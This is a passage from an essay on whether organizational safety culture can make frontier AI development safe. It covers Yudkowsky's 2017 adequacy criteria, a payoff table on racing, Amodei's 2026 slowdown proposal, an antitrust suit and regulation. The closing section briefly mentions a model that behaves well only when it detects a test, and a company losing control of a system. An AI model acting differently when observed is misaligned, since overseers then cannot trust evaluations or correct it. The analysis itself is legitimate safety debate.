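Yudkowsky puts most of the blame on technical difficulty. In an online discussion, he said that everyone would still die even if the social situation improved enormously. Yet he has also written one of the most demanding descriptions of a safe AI organization. Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a document from 2017, lists what he would require:

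- leaders who understand the danger and can be trusted with control
- the ability to keep dangerous research secret
- security good enough to keep out foreign spies
- a real commitment to the common good
- an "alignment mindset"
- enough resources for a lead of at least a year over less cautious rivals

Most of these are qualities of an organization rather than technical methods. Even the alignment mindset is partly about authority, since Yudkowsky wants a technical leader who deeply understands how AI systems think and has practically unlimited influence within the project. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program gave its safety staff similar but more limited power. Yudkowsky therefore agrees with PAIS that organizations matter, but disagrees about whether a good one would be enough and what it would look like.

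Yudkowsky's version of safety culture is much stricter. Everyone on the project would have to expect alignment to be terribly hard, and the board would have to accept that the technical leaders might erase the AI rather than let anyone release it. He calls the mindset "the real killer" because people with ordinary caution can't recognize the deeper kind and so don't know they lack it. He would look for it first among computer security researchers, while Hendrycks and Woodside used open benchmarks and workshops to reach machine-learning researchers.

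He also harshly criticizes research that people choose because they can make progress on it. He thought a billion dollars spent on the field would produce mostly noise. Christiano, who is far more hopeful, agrees that researchers tend to choose tractable problems and that many projects miss the main difficulties. This is a serious criticism of PAIS, which relied on interesting, ready-made problems to attract people.

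The weakness of Yudkowsky's standard is that outsiders can't check whether a project meets it. In 2017 he thought a project could realistically acquire the mindset only by trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares. A company can find out whether its safety staff have the power to stop a launch, but it has no comparable test for whether they are worried in the right way.

### The careful company and the careless one

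New science takes time, and a company that waits for it may lose customers to one that doesn't. As an invented example, suppose two companies share a market worth 10 units. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one rushes, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each company that rushes also creates danger, which reduces both companies' results by an average of 2 units each.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
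|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| **A rushes** | 7, −1 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A is 2 units better off if it rushes, and the same goes for B. So both rush and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 5.

A good culture at A doesn't solve this. If A's managers care enough about safety to give up the 2 units, they stay careful, B rushes, and A gets the worst result in the table. A fine of more than 2 units for rushing, or a reward of more than 2 for being careful, such as better recruits, would change the incentive and make both companies careful. The companies would also slow down without any agreement if they believed that each act of rushing did them more harm than the 4 units of business it wins. Culture affects that belief, because managers who think their company is safer than its rivals will underestimate the harm.

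The companies' staff described the problem in nearly these terms in 2026. In June, according to Quartz, Anthropic called for a way to let companies and governments slow or pause development together. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Their statement mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

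Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the models for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

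Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately but left the limits on pace to be agreed with others. This is what we would expect from the table, since evaluators do little to slow a company down. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same within a day, and that Elon Musk said Amodei was right.

Altman's quick response looks like the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for, in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers until its rivals copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in that practice. But he admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. By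 December, Mowshowitz was reporting that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators all the access it had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. These companies seem to value a reputation for safety, but perhaps less than they value the gains from rushing.

The table is too pessimistic about whether companies will slow down alone. They sometimes do, at least when they have a visible problem. In 2026, OpenAI paused training and withheld a model without waiting for its rivals.

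### Is a slowdown a cartel?

On September 18, four people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that an agreement to slow down gives customers less for their money, and that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the complaint). Much of their evidence is that the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared, which doesn't prove that any company slowed down.

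The legal problem is real, though, because the same table describes price-fixing. Two shops both do better if they keep their prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Antitrust law exists to make them compete because competition benefits their customers. If AI companies compete, customers would get better products sooner but would share the danger. The plaintiffs seem to accept this, as their lead lawyer has said that AI could kill everyone. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026), they object to the companies setting the limits themselves, but not to the companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption.

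Some critics of Amodei object for the same reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share is likely to end badly, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown would suit the leading company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush new companies, and reports that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much to lose may be reluctant to report problems. These objections are a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the pace and choose the evaluators, though they don't show that a slower pace would be a mistake.

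The government is the obvious candidate, and Amodei has asked for a law. His November essay proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, permanent evaluators, a limit on how far AI may build its own successors, and control of the overall pace. Like the fine in the example, such a law would also bind companies that don't want to cooperate. In September, however, President Trump rejected calls for regulation and called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

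A US law also wouldn't bind China. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. China Daily, a state newspaper, said the September proposal drafted rules for a group before announcing who would be in it. The US and Chinese governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

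Even a good law would need some safety culture to work. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't get around, and he has come to think that rules are hopeless where nobody respects their spirit. Evidence from Ontario suggests he is right. Hospitals there reported using the surgical checklist almost every time, but deaths did not fall significantly.

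### What would change people's minds

People who think culture can't be enough should become less sure if safety methods from weaker models keep working on much stronger ones without repairs. This evidence would be stronger if researchers had predicted in writing which methods would last. People who have more faith in culture should lose some if a company investigates every near miss, lets its safety staff stop any test, and still loses control of a system without a smaller failure first. The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's view would come too late to help anyone, so people who trust culture should also take lesser signs seriously, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

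The most informative case on competition would be a company that delays an important model for months over a flaw that customers would never have noticed. If it keeps its staff and market share, or its rivals delay too, then a careful company can survive without a law. If it falls behind and the next company to find such a flaw releases its model anyway, people who rely on culture alone should concede that culture isn't enough. Supporters of a slowdown should reconsider if companies get the extra year or two and still can't explain why their models behave as they do.
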